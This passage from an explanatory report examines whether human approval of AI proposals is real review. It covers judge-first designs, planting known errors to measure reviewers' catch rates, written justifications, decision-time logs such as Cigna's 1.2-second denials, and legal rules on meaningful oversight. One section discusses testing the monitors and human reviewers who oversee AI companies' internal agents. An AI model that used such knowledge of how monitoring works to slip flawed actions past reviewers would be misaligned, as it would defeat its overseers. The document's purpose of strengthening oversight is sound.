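People who read both arguments got 73% of their final answers right, compared with 69% for the others. The difference was not significant, and neither group beat the AI's 75%. But when the AI was wrong, people who had read both arguments were right more often (p < 0.001). They also moved less towards the AI's answer. This is the result an approval gate needs, but it comes from an analysis the researchers had not planned. The study also doesn't purely test withholding the verdict, because participants could ask the AI which option it preferred.

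The evidence on this design is mixed. Opposing arguments made no difference to the fact-checkers in Jain and colleagues' study. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, participants who read both arguments also gave less accurate probabilities overall, perhaps because a good case for each side left them unsure even when the AI was right.

The second experiment gave people far more time. Its 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. They first estimated which option was right, then read the AI's answer with its reasoning, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received a list of points to check, written by the AI. The list did not help. Freelancers got 73% of answers right with it and 74% without it, and it made no significant difference when the AI was wrong.

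Doing the research made people more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people found support for some claim in the AI's reasoning and took it as support for the conclusion. Ten other people did the same research without the AI's help and also got 73% right. Two of them scored higher than all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, but two others did very badly. A group of ten is too small to show which approach is better.

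These participants had judged first, but mostly on subjects they didn't know. A reviewer whose first answer is close to a guess has little reason to resist the AI. Schlicker's participants, by contrast, had first answers worth keeping. Judging first can therefore fail because the first answer contains too little information or because the reviewer abandons a good one.

### Time and skill

Judging first often adds less time than one might expect. Fogliato's radiologists took an average of 191 seconds per X-ray when they judged first and 189 when they saw the AI first. Everett's physicians took 688 seconds per case when they judged first and 631 when they saw the AI first, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference rose to 92 seconds and became statistically significant when the researchers excluded six people who hadn't followed the procedure. In both studies, though, people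 had to examine the whole case in either order. At a gate where reviewers would otherwise glance at a proposal and click, judging first would add much more time.

Blind comparison moves some of the work to the third person, who settles disagreements. In Warren and colleagues' study, replacing one human reader with the AI halved the number of ordinary readings but increased arbitrations by 53%. The researchers estimate that total reading time would still fall by 40% if one arbitration takes as long as five ordinary readings. The saving would be smaller if the AI disagreed with the human reader more often or if arbitrations took longer.

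People may also resist the extra effort. Buçinca and colleagues found that participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that best kept them from following wrong suggestions. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) recommends encouraging people to attempt a task before getting help, but found that access to the AI from the start can also have advantages. It warns that a forced delay may frustrate people who want quick help with routine work.

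Judging first may be worth some of this burden if it keeps people able to do the work. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that regular unassisted diagnosis could preserve skill that doctors would lose by leaving the task to an AI. This is plausible, since the reviewer practises on every case, but their trial was far too short to test it. Participants also lost confidence in their own answers as the AI kept contradicting them, so practice may help less if it makes competent reviewers doubt themselves.

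Judging first suits diagnoses, labels and estimates, which a reviewer can produce about as easily as she can check them. It suits a coding agent's output less well, because a developer who wrote her own version first would have done the agent's job. She can still set limits before the agent starts, as the developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study did, and then check the agent's plan against those limits.

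## How can planted errors measure whether review is real?

People who run an approval gate can measure its catch rate by planting errors, which are known mistakes that reach the reviewer looking like any other proposal. In one-off experiments, researchers altered ChatGPT's diagnoses and showed 1,053 testers a dangerous command. An employer can keep planting errors in a working queue.

### Planting an error, step by step

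Take a software team where an AI agent proposes code changes and a developer approves each one before it goes into the product. The team could run a planting programme like this:

1. Choose the kinds of error to test, such as a change that removes a security check. The most useful ones are those that would do serious harm or that the agent has made before.
2. Put the errors where real ones would appear. A planted change should come through the usual queue with the usual summary from the agent.
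3. Make sure that approval can't cause harm. Software should stop a planted change from reaching the product even if the developer approves it, and tell her afterwards what it was.
4. Record what she does and why. If she rejects the change because of its formatting, she hasn't caught the missing security check.
5. Score good proposals too. Someone else checks a sample of ordinary changes, and the team counts how many of the good ones she rejected, since a catch rate can mislead on its own.

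The result can depend on which errors are planted. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems review them. The best system found 71 and the worst found 30. Seven errors were missed by every system, and in all seven Litvak had deleted information from the paper instead of inserting a mistake. A test with only inserted mistakes would not have revealed this weakness. These reviewers were AI systems, but people also overlook what is left out, as Skitka's students did when their aid failed to announce an event.

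### Weapons that aren't in the bag

Airports have planted errors on a large scale for decades. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that the US aviation regulator was about to introduce threat image projection, which adds pictures of guns and other weapons to the X-ray images of passengers' bags. Missing one of these fictional weapons harms nobody. Many airports around the world now use the system, typically on 1% to 4% of bags. When a screener presses the button for a suspected threat, the system immediately tells her whether the item was fictional. If it was, she examines the bag again without it; otherwise, staff inspect the bag further.

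*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed nearly 1.2 million of these planted images, shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. It compared their scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their baggage. Screeners who did better on the planted images also found more of the real items. Those who scored one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

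Screeners found 79% of the items in covert tests, a lower rate than for planted images. A screener who catches 90% of planted images will therefore probably catch fewer than 90% of real weapons. The planted-image score is better for comparing screeners, or for following a checkpoint over time, than for estimating how many weapons get through.

The airport's system also couldn't measure the false rejection rate. Screeners often stop a bag for a legitimate reason, such as too much liquid, so the number of bags they stop doesn't show how often they raise a false alarm. Systems that insert complete images of bags, some with a weapon and some without, can measure both rates.

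### Known answers in laboratories, labelling and software

American clinical laboratories have to process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside those of real patients, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. Similarly, companies that buy data labels from crowd workers often mix in items whose answers they already know, and drop workers who get too many of them wrong.

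Known-answer items test for rubber-stamping only if some of them carry a wrong AI suggestion. Otherwise, a labeller who accepts every suggestion gets full marks. In moderation, people also disagree about the right answers. A platform could use only posts on which a panel of experienced moderators agreed, but those would be easier than many posts in the real queue.

Software engineers have used planted errors since the 1970s to estimate how many real errors remain in a program, a method called error seeding. Suppose a team plants S errors and reviewers find s of them, along with n real errors. If reviewers find real errors at the same rate as planted ones, then n is the same fraction of all the real errors as s is of S, so

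estimated number of real errors = n × S/s.

Say a team plants 20 errors among 1,000 proposals. Reviewers catch 10 of them and also reject 15 other proposals that turn out to be bad. The estimated number of bad proposals, excluding the planted ones, is 15 × 20/10 = 30, so reviewers probably approved about 15 of them. This also gives an estimate of b, the share of proposals that are bad. The count n, which is 15 here, should include only rejections that someone has confirmed were justified, because reviewers reject good proposals too.

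The method depends on real and planted errors being equally hard to find. Beck and colleagues' crowd workers caught 82% of typing errors but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. If a queue held 100 real errors of the harder kind and all the planted errors were typing mistakes, reviewers with the same detection rates would find 31 of the real errors and 82% of the planted ones. The formula would then put the total number of real errors at 31/0.82, or about 38. The team would believe that reviewers had missed 7 errors when they had missed 69. It is safer to plant several kinds of error and calculate a separate estimate for each.

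### How many planted errors are enough?

A perfect score on a short test is weak evidence that a reviewer misses few errors. A reviewer who misses 14% of errors in the long run still has about a 5% chance (0.86^20) of catching all 20 planted errors. A perfect score on 20 errors therefore rules out only miss rates above about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

| Planted errors | If she catches all of them, her true miss rate could still be | If she catches half, her true catch rate is between |
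|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 27% and 73% |
| 100 | 3% | 40% and 60% |
| 300 | 1% | 44% and 56% |

These ranges assume that the planted errors are a fair sample of the errors that matter and that catching one doesn't affect whether the reviewer catches the next.

Pooling reviewers' results gives a precise catch rate for the gate much sooner. Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command each. Their combined results put the group's catch rate between about 12% and 16%, but provide almost no information about any one tester.

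Comparing individual screeners takes far more data. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners rather than chance. Reaching a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first impression or for comparing groups, took about 100 planted images per screener. The researchers recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for a screener, such as compulsory retraining. That took 159 images per screener in the first half-year of the data and 324 in the last. The number rose because more screeners were scoring near the top, where it is hard to tell them apart. In the last half-year, 82% of screeners had seen fewer than 324 images.

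At this airport's planting rate of 2.9%, a reviewer has to check nearly 3,500 proposals to see 100 planted errors. A content moderator who judges 1,500 posts a day would reach that number within three days, but someone who reviews 20 code changes a day would need most of a working year.

### Experts checking an AI judge of teaching videos

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) used planted errors to test experts reviewing an AI's judgements. EduPanel is an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on aspects such as factual accuracy and how well the pace suits the intended pupil. Twelve people with teaching experience first rated 12 videos on ten aspects without help. They then saw EduPanel's scores and reasons, recorded how far they agreed with each score, and could revise their own ratings.

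The researchers had replaced some of EduPanel's scores with wrong ones, each at least two points from the original. They told the experts that the assistant could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its scores. In their analysis, they kept 26 planted errors that an expert could verify from the video.

If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 out of 5 counts as an objection, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct scores. From these rates,

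d′ = z(0.44) − z(0.10) = −0.15 + 1.28 ≈ 1.1

c = −½ [z(0.44) + z(0.10)] = −½ (−0.15 − 1.28) ≈ 0.7

A d′ of 1.1 means the experts could tell wrong scores from correct ones, but not well. A criterion of 0.7 means they were reluctant to object. With the same ability and a neutral threshold, they would have caught about 71% of the errors but objected to 29% of the correct scores. The criterion depends partly on what the researchers counted as an objection, since including a lukewarm 3 would have raised both rates.

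Experts caught bigger errors more often. They objected to 29% of scores that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. A four-point error on a five-point scale turns the worst score into the best or the reverse, yet the experts let nearly half of these pass.

More than a quarter of the scores the experts saw had been altered, a far higher share of errors than most real queues would contain. The scores treated as correct are also open to question, because one researcher settled them after reading the AI's comments. However, the results barely changed when Dong and colleagues used the experts' own unaided ratings as the standard.

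### Noticing an error and acting on it

The experts seldom changed their own ratings, regardless of what they thought of the AI's scores. They revised 21% of their ratings when the AI's score was a planted error and 17% when it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad score without changing their own rating.

Experts in this study failed to object to more than half of the planted errors, but leaving a rating alone was often the right response. They had already rated the video themselves, so an expert who spotted a wrong AI score could keep her own. Experts rarely moved their ratings towards the planted errors. Only about 17% of the revisions made after a planted error moved towards the false score and away from the correct one, or roughly 11 of 312 ratings. Having rated the video first protected the experts from adopting the errors, which is also what the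 blind comparison designs in breast screening are meant to do.

An approval gate doesn't offer that protection. If the reviewer doubts a proposal but approves it anyway, the result is the same as if she had noticed nothing. A planting programme should therefore base the catch rate on her decision, not her opinion.

Asking for both is still useful because they point to different remedies. Reviewers who don't notice the errors may need better evidence on the screen, more time or more knowledge of the subject. Reviewers who notice an error but approve the proposal anyway may find rejecting it too much work, as Beck and colleagues' participants seem to have done when they had to type in a correction. They may also doubt that they have the authority to reject it.

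### Rare errors are easier to miss

In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching images miss targets more often when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. As the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

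Later work found the same effect in professionals. In a breast-screening study described in *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, readers missed 30% of cancers in the clinical setting but only 12% of the same cancers when they appeared in a set where cancer was common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a baggage-screening game found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

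Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, describe the effect mainly as a higher threshold for reporting rare targets, with little change in d′. People may also give up searching sooner. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in the title of their study, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. Whatever the cause, experiments with frequent errors probably overstate how often reviewers catch errors at gates where errors are rare.

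Planting makes errors more common, so it may also make reviewers better at finding them. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for a T or an O among similar letters. In one experiment, the researchers added screens with planted targets, 80% one letter and 20% the other, and measured how many ordinary targets the students found.

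| Target letter | Found without planting | Found with planting |
|---|---|---|
| Planted often | 70.5% | 78.9% |
| Planted rarely | 66.9% | 69.9% |

Only the gain for the often-planted letter was statistically significant. False alarms stayed below 2%, so the students hadn't just become more willing to report a target. When nobody told them whether they had found the planted letter, planting still helped, but only with the often-planted one. Code changes vary far more than letters, but the result suggests that if the software team plants only missing security checks, its developers may learn to look for those and get no better at finding anything else.

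Planted errors may not help reviewers catch more real ones. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes how Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for the prevalence effect. The only one that worked was adding bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and it also increased false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, screening with known cases inserted found no more cancers than having two people screen each image.

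If planting errors does improve vigilance, the score applies only to review with planting in place. If a team runs a test for a month, reports a good result and then stops, its real catch rate will probably fall without the team noticing. Airports avoid this problem by planting continuously.

Planted errors distort the catch rate most where real errors are rarest. If one proposal in 1,000 is bad, planting errors in 3% of the queue makes bad proposals about 30 times as common, and the catch rate may be a poor measure of how people reviewed before. Planting one error per 1,000 proposals would only double the frequency of bad proposals, but the team would need 20,000 proposals to plant 20 errors.

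### Can reviewers tell which errors are planted?

Some planted weapons look artificial because they seem to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, or lie at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 professional screeners search bags from an airport's own system. Items that seemed to pass through other objects were no easier to find. Badly aligned items were easier to find, but only about one image in six had this flaw. The researchers estimate that without it, the miss rate at that airport would rise from 11.7% to 12.8%.

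Reviewers could more easily recognize a planted error in text as planted, for example if its style differs from the AI's or the agent's summary contradicts it. The software team could avoid this by reusing the agent's real mistakes. But any collection of past mistakes contains only those that someone noticed, so it leaves out the hardest ones to find. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record how people reviewed each AI output and then track the defects found later, including their severity and how long they took to find. Defects that reviewers missed would be good models for the next planted errors.

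Reviewers may also learn to recognise the test items. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, catch rates for planted images rose over the four years, with at least 10% of the images replaced each year. The data can't show whether screeners got better at finding weapons or just became familiar with the images. The researchers recommend replacing the easiest images once the average catch rate approaches 90%.

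Screeners who know about the planting can also make a more dangerous mistake. If they only ever see planted weapons, they may assume that a bag is harmless once the system shows that the suspicious item wasn't planted. Buser and colleagues argue for regular covert tests with real items partly for this reason. The software team has the same problem if a developer flags a defect, learns that it wasn't planted and concludes that the code must be fine.

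### Testing the reviewers at AI companies

Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to test the staff who oversee their internal AI agents. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people review about 50 of them. Apollo Research has planted failures to test two companies' automated monitors, but nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review the flagged records.

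The report proposes planting flaws throughout the agents' activity and counting how many get past both the monitors and the people. This measures how well the whole system catches flaws, but a flaw the monitors miss may never reach a person who could reject it. To learn anything about the reviewers, the company would have to record where each flaw got through. It would also have to plant flaws at a higher rate than airports do, because at 3% of 50 reviews a week, planting 100 would take more than 15 months.

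Pistillo and colleagues also suggest planting flawed AI proposals among the decisions a company reserves for people, such as whether to release a model, and reporting how many the staff override. A company makes few such decisions, so it could hardly plant 20 flawed proposals among them. Practice decisions, prepared like real ones, would give more data, though the people making them would know nothing was at stake.

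### Deceiving the people who do the checking

A covert test deceives the staff it is meant to help. A reviewer who discovers that her employer has been feeding her false proposals may feel under suspicion, and may put her effort into spotting tests. Still, *Human review*, guidance from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as one way to make sure a human reviewer's input is meaningful. It presents this as an option, not as something it expects of every organisation.

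Employers can announce that they plant errors without saying which errors are planted. The screeners in Buser and colleagues' study knew that the system was monitoring their performance, and Becker and colleagues cite research in which baggage screeners said planted images made the job more engaging. But people who suspect a test behave differently, so Pistillo and colleagues warn that scores will probably overstate real detection. If the planting never stops, however, that suspicion becomes a normal part of the job, and a reviewer who thinks any proposal could be a test has a reason to read them all.

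How the employer uses the scores probably matters as much as the secrecy. If one reviewer catches 10 of 20 planted errors and another catches 13, the difference could easily be chance, so disciplining the first would be unfair as well as bad for trust. The employer could start by reporting only the group's catch rate, which needs fewer errors per person and shows whether the gate works. If most reviewers miss the same planted error, the screen probably isn't showing them what they need to see, so retraining one reviewer won't fix the problem.

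## Do written reasons and records prove that someone checked?

An organisation that doesn't test its reviewers with planted errors has to judge them by their records, such as written reasons, the time they took or the number of proposals they rejected. Courts and regulators usually have to do the same, because they get involved only after the decision.

Many systems ask for a reason only when the reviewer disagrees. A doctor who overrides a drug alert may have to type an explanation, while a doctor who heeds it just cancels the order. Agreeing is therefore less work, and the record contains reasons for rejections but not for approvals, which are the decisions that need explaining if the concern is rubber-stamping.

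### Who has to write the reason?

A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose a reviewer cares only about her own time. Approving a bad proposal costs her m minutes of trouble later, rejecting a good one costs her f minutes, and writing a reason takes r minutes. If p is her estimate of the chance that a proposal is bad, and only rejections need a reason, she saves time by rejecting when

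p × m > (1 − p) × f + r, or p > (f + r)/(m + f).

If only approvals need a reason, r changes sign and the threshold becomes (f − r)/(m + f). If both decisions need one, r cancels out. The table shows the results when a reason takes four minutes to write.

| Reason required for | She rejects if p is above (m = 30, f = 10) | She rejects if p is above (m = 3, f = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 25% | 25% |
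| Rejections only | 35% | Never rejects |
| Approvals only | 15% | Always rejects |
| Both | 25% | 25% |

In the last column, someone else suffers most of the harm from a mistake, so avoiding four minutes of typing matters more to the reviewer than everything she knows about the proposal. Real reviewers are less calculating, and most would stop a command they could see was dangerous. But the effect is in the same direction as in Beck and colleagues' study, where labellers rejected fewer values when a rejection meant typing a correction.

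Requiring a reason for every decision removes the bias toward approval, but at four minutes each, writing reasons for 1,000 proposals would take about 67 hours. Writing them only for the 30 rejections would take two hours, which probably explains why so many systems require only those. A reviewer who has to justify the other 970 decisions will also soon start pasting the same reason into each one. A compromise is to require reasons for a random sample of both approvals and rejections, and to have someone read them.

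The model also assumes that writing a reason doesn't make the reviewer check more carefully. If it did, her d′ might rise, which could justify the time spent writing the reason.

### Does having to answer for a decision make people check?

In psychology, accountability is the expectation of having to justify oneself. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested its effects in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), using students and the kind of simulated flight described in Skitka's report to NASA. They held some students accountable for overall performance, some for the accuracy of their decisions, and others for their response time or for how well they tracked the moving target. Students accountable for overall performance or accuracy made fewer omission and commission errors. Accountability for response time or tracking did not have this benefit, so an employer who asks moderators to justify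 a slow hour but never a wrong approval is holding them accountable for the wrong thing.

The result did not carry over to professionals. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues also imposed accountability on airline pilots in a simulator, and it made no significant difference to their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation did check it against other instruments more often and made fewer errors. But the researchers found this correlation in a post hoc analysis, and conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more. It may also be hard to make pilots feel more accountable when their licences already depend on their performance.

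*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance in a Visual Search Task?* reports an experiment in which 52 students distinguished friend from enemy in a simulated combat task, using an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were held accountable. The groups were small, so this is modest evidence that accountability helps people resist a bad aid.

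In these experiments, accountability meant being held responsible for one's performance. A required reason instead makes people explain how they reached a decision, whether or not anyone learns if it was right. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* tested this requirement without AI by having participants justify their judgements on randomly chosen trials. The researchers expected this to help on problems that required weighing several pieces of information, but it changed neither accuracy nor how people made their judgements. It only lowered their confidence, which could be harmful at an approval gate if reviewers who doubt themselves defer to the AI.

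In a ten-month forecasting tournament, the organisers randomly assigned more than a thousand people to answer for their results, their reasoning, both or neither. People who answered for their results made more accurate forecasts than those who answered for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. But people who answered for their reasoning shared their knowledge more effectively, and observers who read that reasoning became more accurate. Written reasons may therefore be worth collecting for the colleagues who learn from them, even if they do little to improve the writer's own accuracy.

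Forecasters eventually find out what happened, but many reviewers never do. To hold moderators or hiring managers accountable for results, an organization needs a way to find out which of their decisions were wrong, such as planting errors or getting a second opinion on a sample.

### What the antibiotic trial tested

The best-known evidence for required reasons comes from a trial on antibiotics, which doctors often prescribe for colds and other infections that the drugs don't help. In *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, Meeker and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles, with 248 clinicians, to different combinations of three measures for 18 months. One measure, called accountable justification, required a written reason.

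The trial's protocol, *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment of acute respiratory infections*, describes an alert that appeared when a clinician ordered an antibiotic for a diagnosis that didn't call for one. The alert summarised the guideline. To go ahead, the clinician had to type a reason in her own words, with no ready-made reasons to choose from. The alert warned her that other clinicians would be able to see the reason in the patient's record. If she left the box empty, the record would state that she had given no justification. If she cancelled the order, she didn't have to write anything.

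With the justification requirement, the rate of inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2% to 5.2%. It also fell in the control practices, from 24.1% to 13.1%, perhaps partly because clinicians there knew they were in a study. Meeker and colleagues estimated that the requirement lowered the rate by 7 percentage points beyond the fall in the control group.

Much of the benefit disappeared when the alerts stopped. Twelve months later, prescribing in the justification group had risen from 6.1% to 10.2%, according to USC Price School's *Findings indicate that low-cost interventions could continue to work if adopted long term*. The follow-up put the rate at the end of the trial slightly higher than the original paper did. Over the same year, prescribing in the control clinics fell from about 14% to 12%, so the gap between the groups shrank from roughly 8 points to about 2. The clinicians had evidently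 not formed a lasting habit of thinking harder about each prescription. Prescribing rose less, from 4.8% to 6.3%, under another of the three measures, which compared clinicians' prescribing rates with their colleagues'.

The trial was successful, and it is good evidence that people avoid the option that requires a written reason. It didn't test whether giving a reason helps them tell good advice from bad, so it isn't evidence that written reasons prevent rubber-stamping. Like other prescribing alerts, this one was a proposal not to prescribe, and only clinicians who rejected it had to explain themselves. Clinicians rejected it less often, which was a good result because the guideline was nearly always right. If an AI proposed a wrong diagnosis and doctors had to justify disagreeing with it, the same pressure would push them towards the wrong diagnosis.

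The clinicians' problem was also different from a reviewer's. Most doctors already know that antibiotics don't cure colds. They prescribe them out of habit or because a patient expects it, and a moment's embarrassment may be enough to stop them. A reviewer often doesn't know that a plausible proposal is wrong, and embarrassment won't help them find the error.

It probably also mattered that a colleague who opened the patient's record could see a weak excuse. A reason typed into an approval log may have no reader. Users can also avoid an alert that depends on what they enter. For example, a clinician who wanted to prescribe without explaining could record a diagnosis for which antibiotics are appropriate. Anyone who introduces a justification rule should check for such workarounds before counting a fall in disagreements or approvals as a success.

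### A reason that the AI has already written

Written reasons can still be useful as evidence that a reviewer checked, even if writing them doesn't improve decisions. How useful they are depends on whether someone who hadn't checked could have written the same thing.

A good written reason is weaker evidence that a reviewer checked when the reviewer could have paraphrased the AI's argument. Suppose half of a gate's reviewers check the evidence and half don't. If the AI shows only its answer, nine in ten of the reviewers who check write a specific, relevant reason, and two in ten of those who don't check manage to guess one. A manager who reads such a reason can be 82% sure that its writer checked (0.9/1.1). If the AI also shows an argument for its answer, reviewers who don't check can paraphrase it, so nine in ten of them write a good reason too. The manager can then be only 50% sure, the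 same as before she read it. The causal-inference analysts' explanations were weak evidence of checking because most of the analysts repeated at least one of their agent's arguments.

People can also be sincere and wrong about what they checked. Pilots in Mosier and colleagues' simulator tended to remember, when explaining their decisions afterwards, warning signs they would have expected but that never appeared. A pilot who follows a false alarm and then honestly reports several supporting signs leaves a record that shows more evidence than there was. A reviewer who writes her reason after accepting a proposal could make the same mistake.

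Designers can ask reviewers for details that are harder to copy from the AI's proposal. A radiologist could record the size and position of a bleed before the AI's measurements appear. A developer could list the files that a command would delete, which she would have to look up if the agent hadn't named them. A hiring manager could quote a line from a candidate's work sample that counts against the AI's score. Someone else can check these answers against the source material and catch false ones. They can't do that with "I reviewed the scan and agree" or a paragraph of general medical reasoning.

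Asking the reviewer a question about the source works as a check only if she answers it herself. If she pastes the question into another chatbot, a specific answer shows that some system looked at the source, but it is little evidence that she did.

### Seconds, clicks and overrides

Software can also record what reviewers do without asking them for anything. The easiest thing to record is how long they take to decide, and a notorious example comes from an American insurance company.

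In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a system used by the health insurer Cigna. Software compared the diagnosis on each claim with the tests and procedures that Cigna considered acceptable for it, and flagged mismatches. Company doctors then signed the denials in batches. According to internal documents, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that 50 denials took about ten seconds.

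Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the system sped up payment for common procedures, and that the review did not deny anyone care because it took place after treatment. But patients could still be left with the bill.

The average leaves room for only a few careful decisions. If the doctors had spent a full minute on one claim in every 100, the other 99 would have averaged 0.6 seconds, which is too short to open a patient's file and read it. The figure is therefore strong evidence that a doctor didn't examine most of these claims individually, although it doesn't show that the denials were wrong. If the software was applying a simple list of covered codes, it may have done so correctly. In that case the doctor's signature added no protection, and Cigna could more accurately have described the denials as automatic.

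A long decision time is much weaker evidence that a reviewer checked than a very short one is that they didn't. The reviewer may have been reading closely, answering the phone or, like some participants in *Looks Fine to Me*, running checks that couldn't have exposed the error. If an employer sets a minimum time, meeting it will mostly show that the reviewer waited.

A record of whether the reviewer opened the source material is more informative. If the approval screen doesn't show the scan or contract, a reviewer who never opened it can't have checked the proposal against it. Suppose a log shows that reviewers opened the source for 400 of 1,000 proposals. Then they checked at most 40% of the proposals against the source. If they chose those 400 without any clue as to which proposals were bad, they can have caught at most about 40% of the errors that only the source would reveal. The true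 figure could be far lower, because a reviewer can open a file without reading it.

Override rates have the same weakness as approval rates, but an override rate of zero can still suggest that a reviewer isn't checking. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of bad proposals and never rejects a good one. If 3% of proposals are bad, she has less than a 1% chance of approving 200 in a row, so a run that long should raise questions about whether she is checking. If only one proposal in 1,000 is bad, she has about an 85% chance of approving 200 in a row, so the same run is almost no evidence either way.

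All these records are more useful for detecting rubber-stamping than for ruling it out, and they become less useful once reviewers know their employer relies on them. For example, a reviewer who has to show an override rate of 3% can reject every thirty-third proposal without checking any of them.

### What happens to the person who disagreed?

Records can also be used against the people who keep them. If a hospital stores the AI's finding next to the radiologist's decision, a patient's lawyer can later show that the radiologist overruled a correct warning.

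Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment led by Michael Bernstein and published in *NEJM AI* that June. More than 1,300 mock jurors considered invented malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist had missed a brain bleed that left the patient with irreversible damage. In the other, the radiologist had missed a lung cancer and the patient died. Some jurors read that an AI had flagged the problem, and others read that the AI had missed it too.

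Bettelheim reports that when the AI had flagged the problem, 72.9% of participants sided with the patient in the bleed case and 78.7% in the cancer case. Both shares were higher than when the AI had agreed with the radiologist. The percentages alone don't measure the effect of the disagreement, since many jurors would side with a badly injured patient anyway. Fewer participants ruled against the radiologist when they learned how often the AI made mistakes. Without that information, they may have assumed that an AI's warning is nearly always right.

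The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, so the AI's opinion changed only the blame. This gives radiologists a reason to agree with the AI. Agreeing when it flags a bleed avoids the risk of overruling a correct warning, and agreeing when it flags nothing means the AI made the same mistake if there was one. Bernstein worries that doctors will order unneeded scans to protect themselves, which would raise costs and make patients anxious. In signal detection terms, fear of a lawsuit raises the threshold for rejecting a proposal but doesn't improve d′.

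The participants read short descriptions, with no lawyers, expert witnesses or fellow jurors to argue with, and Bettelheim notes that real cases have set few precedents so far. But a doctor's behaviour depends on what she fears a jury would do, and the headlines alone could affect that fear.

A follow-up experiment, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, tested whether the radiologist's workflow affected blame. The 282 participants read about a similar case. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care after reviewing the scan once, compared with 53% after two reviews. If half of the participants read each version, the true difference is probably between about 11 and 33 percentage points. The team's earlier work used the same hypothetical case, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers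 medical liability perception*.

In the story, the second look found nothing and the patient suffered the same harm. The participants gave credit for a record of effort, which seems fair to the radiologist, since a careful person can still be wrong. A hospital could reasonably respond by having radiologists look twice and record that they did, but that record can reduce its legal risk whether or not the second look catches any errors.

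In November 2026 the American Medical Association also called for federal and state laws that would shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. If such a law protected only doctors who followed the AI, agreeing with it would become even safer for them. The law would have to protect reasonable rejections on the same terms as reasonable approvals to leave the decision to the doctor's judgement. The association also wants AI companies to disclose performance data, which would give juries the error rates that made Bernstein's participants more lenient.

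### What the law counts as real review

Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" when these have legal or similarly significant effects, with some exceptions. Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, a company can't avoid this rule by having an employee click "approve" as a token gesture. The guidelines require a reviewer who considers all the relevant data and has the authority and competence to change the decision.

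Courts have looked at how decisions were made in practice. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered a case in which Uber had deactivated drivers its software flagged for suspected fraud. Uber said employees had reviewed the cases, but the court was not convinced that their role was much more than symbolic. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores lenders use. It held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. This near-zero override rate helped to show that the person at the end of the process was not really deciding.

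The EU's AI Act names automation bias, the possible tendency to over-rely on a system's output. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of this tendency and can disregard or reverse the output. Organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. As passed in 2024, the Act applied these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and lending.

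Awareness of automation bias is a weak requirement, since explaining the bias to the students in Skitka's study reduced only one of its two kinds of error. A company could train its staff, give them a button to reverse the AI's output and keep every log, and its reviewers might still miss most bad proposals. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share that they have to catch.

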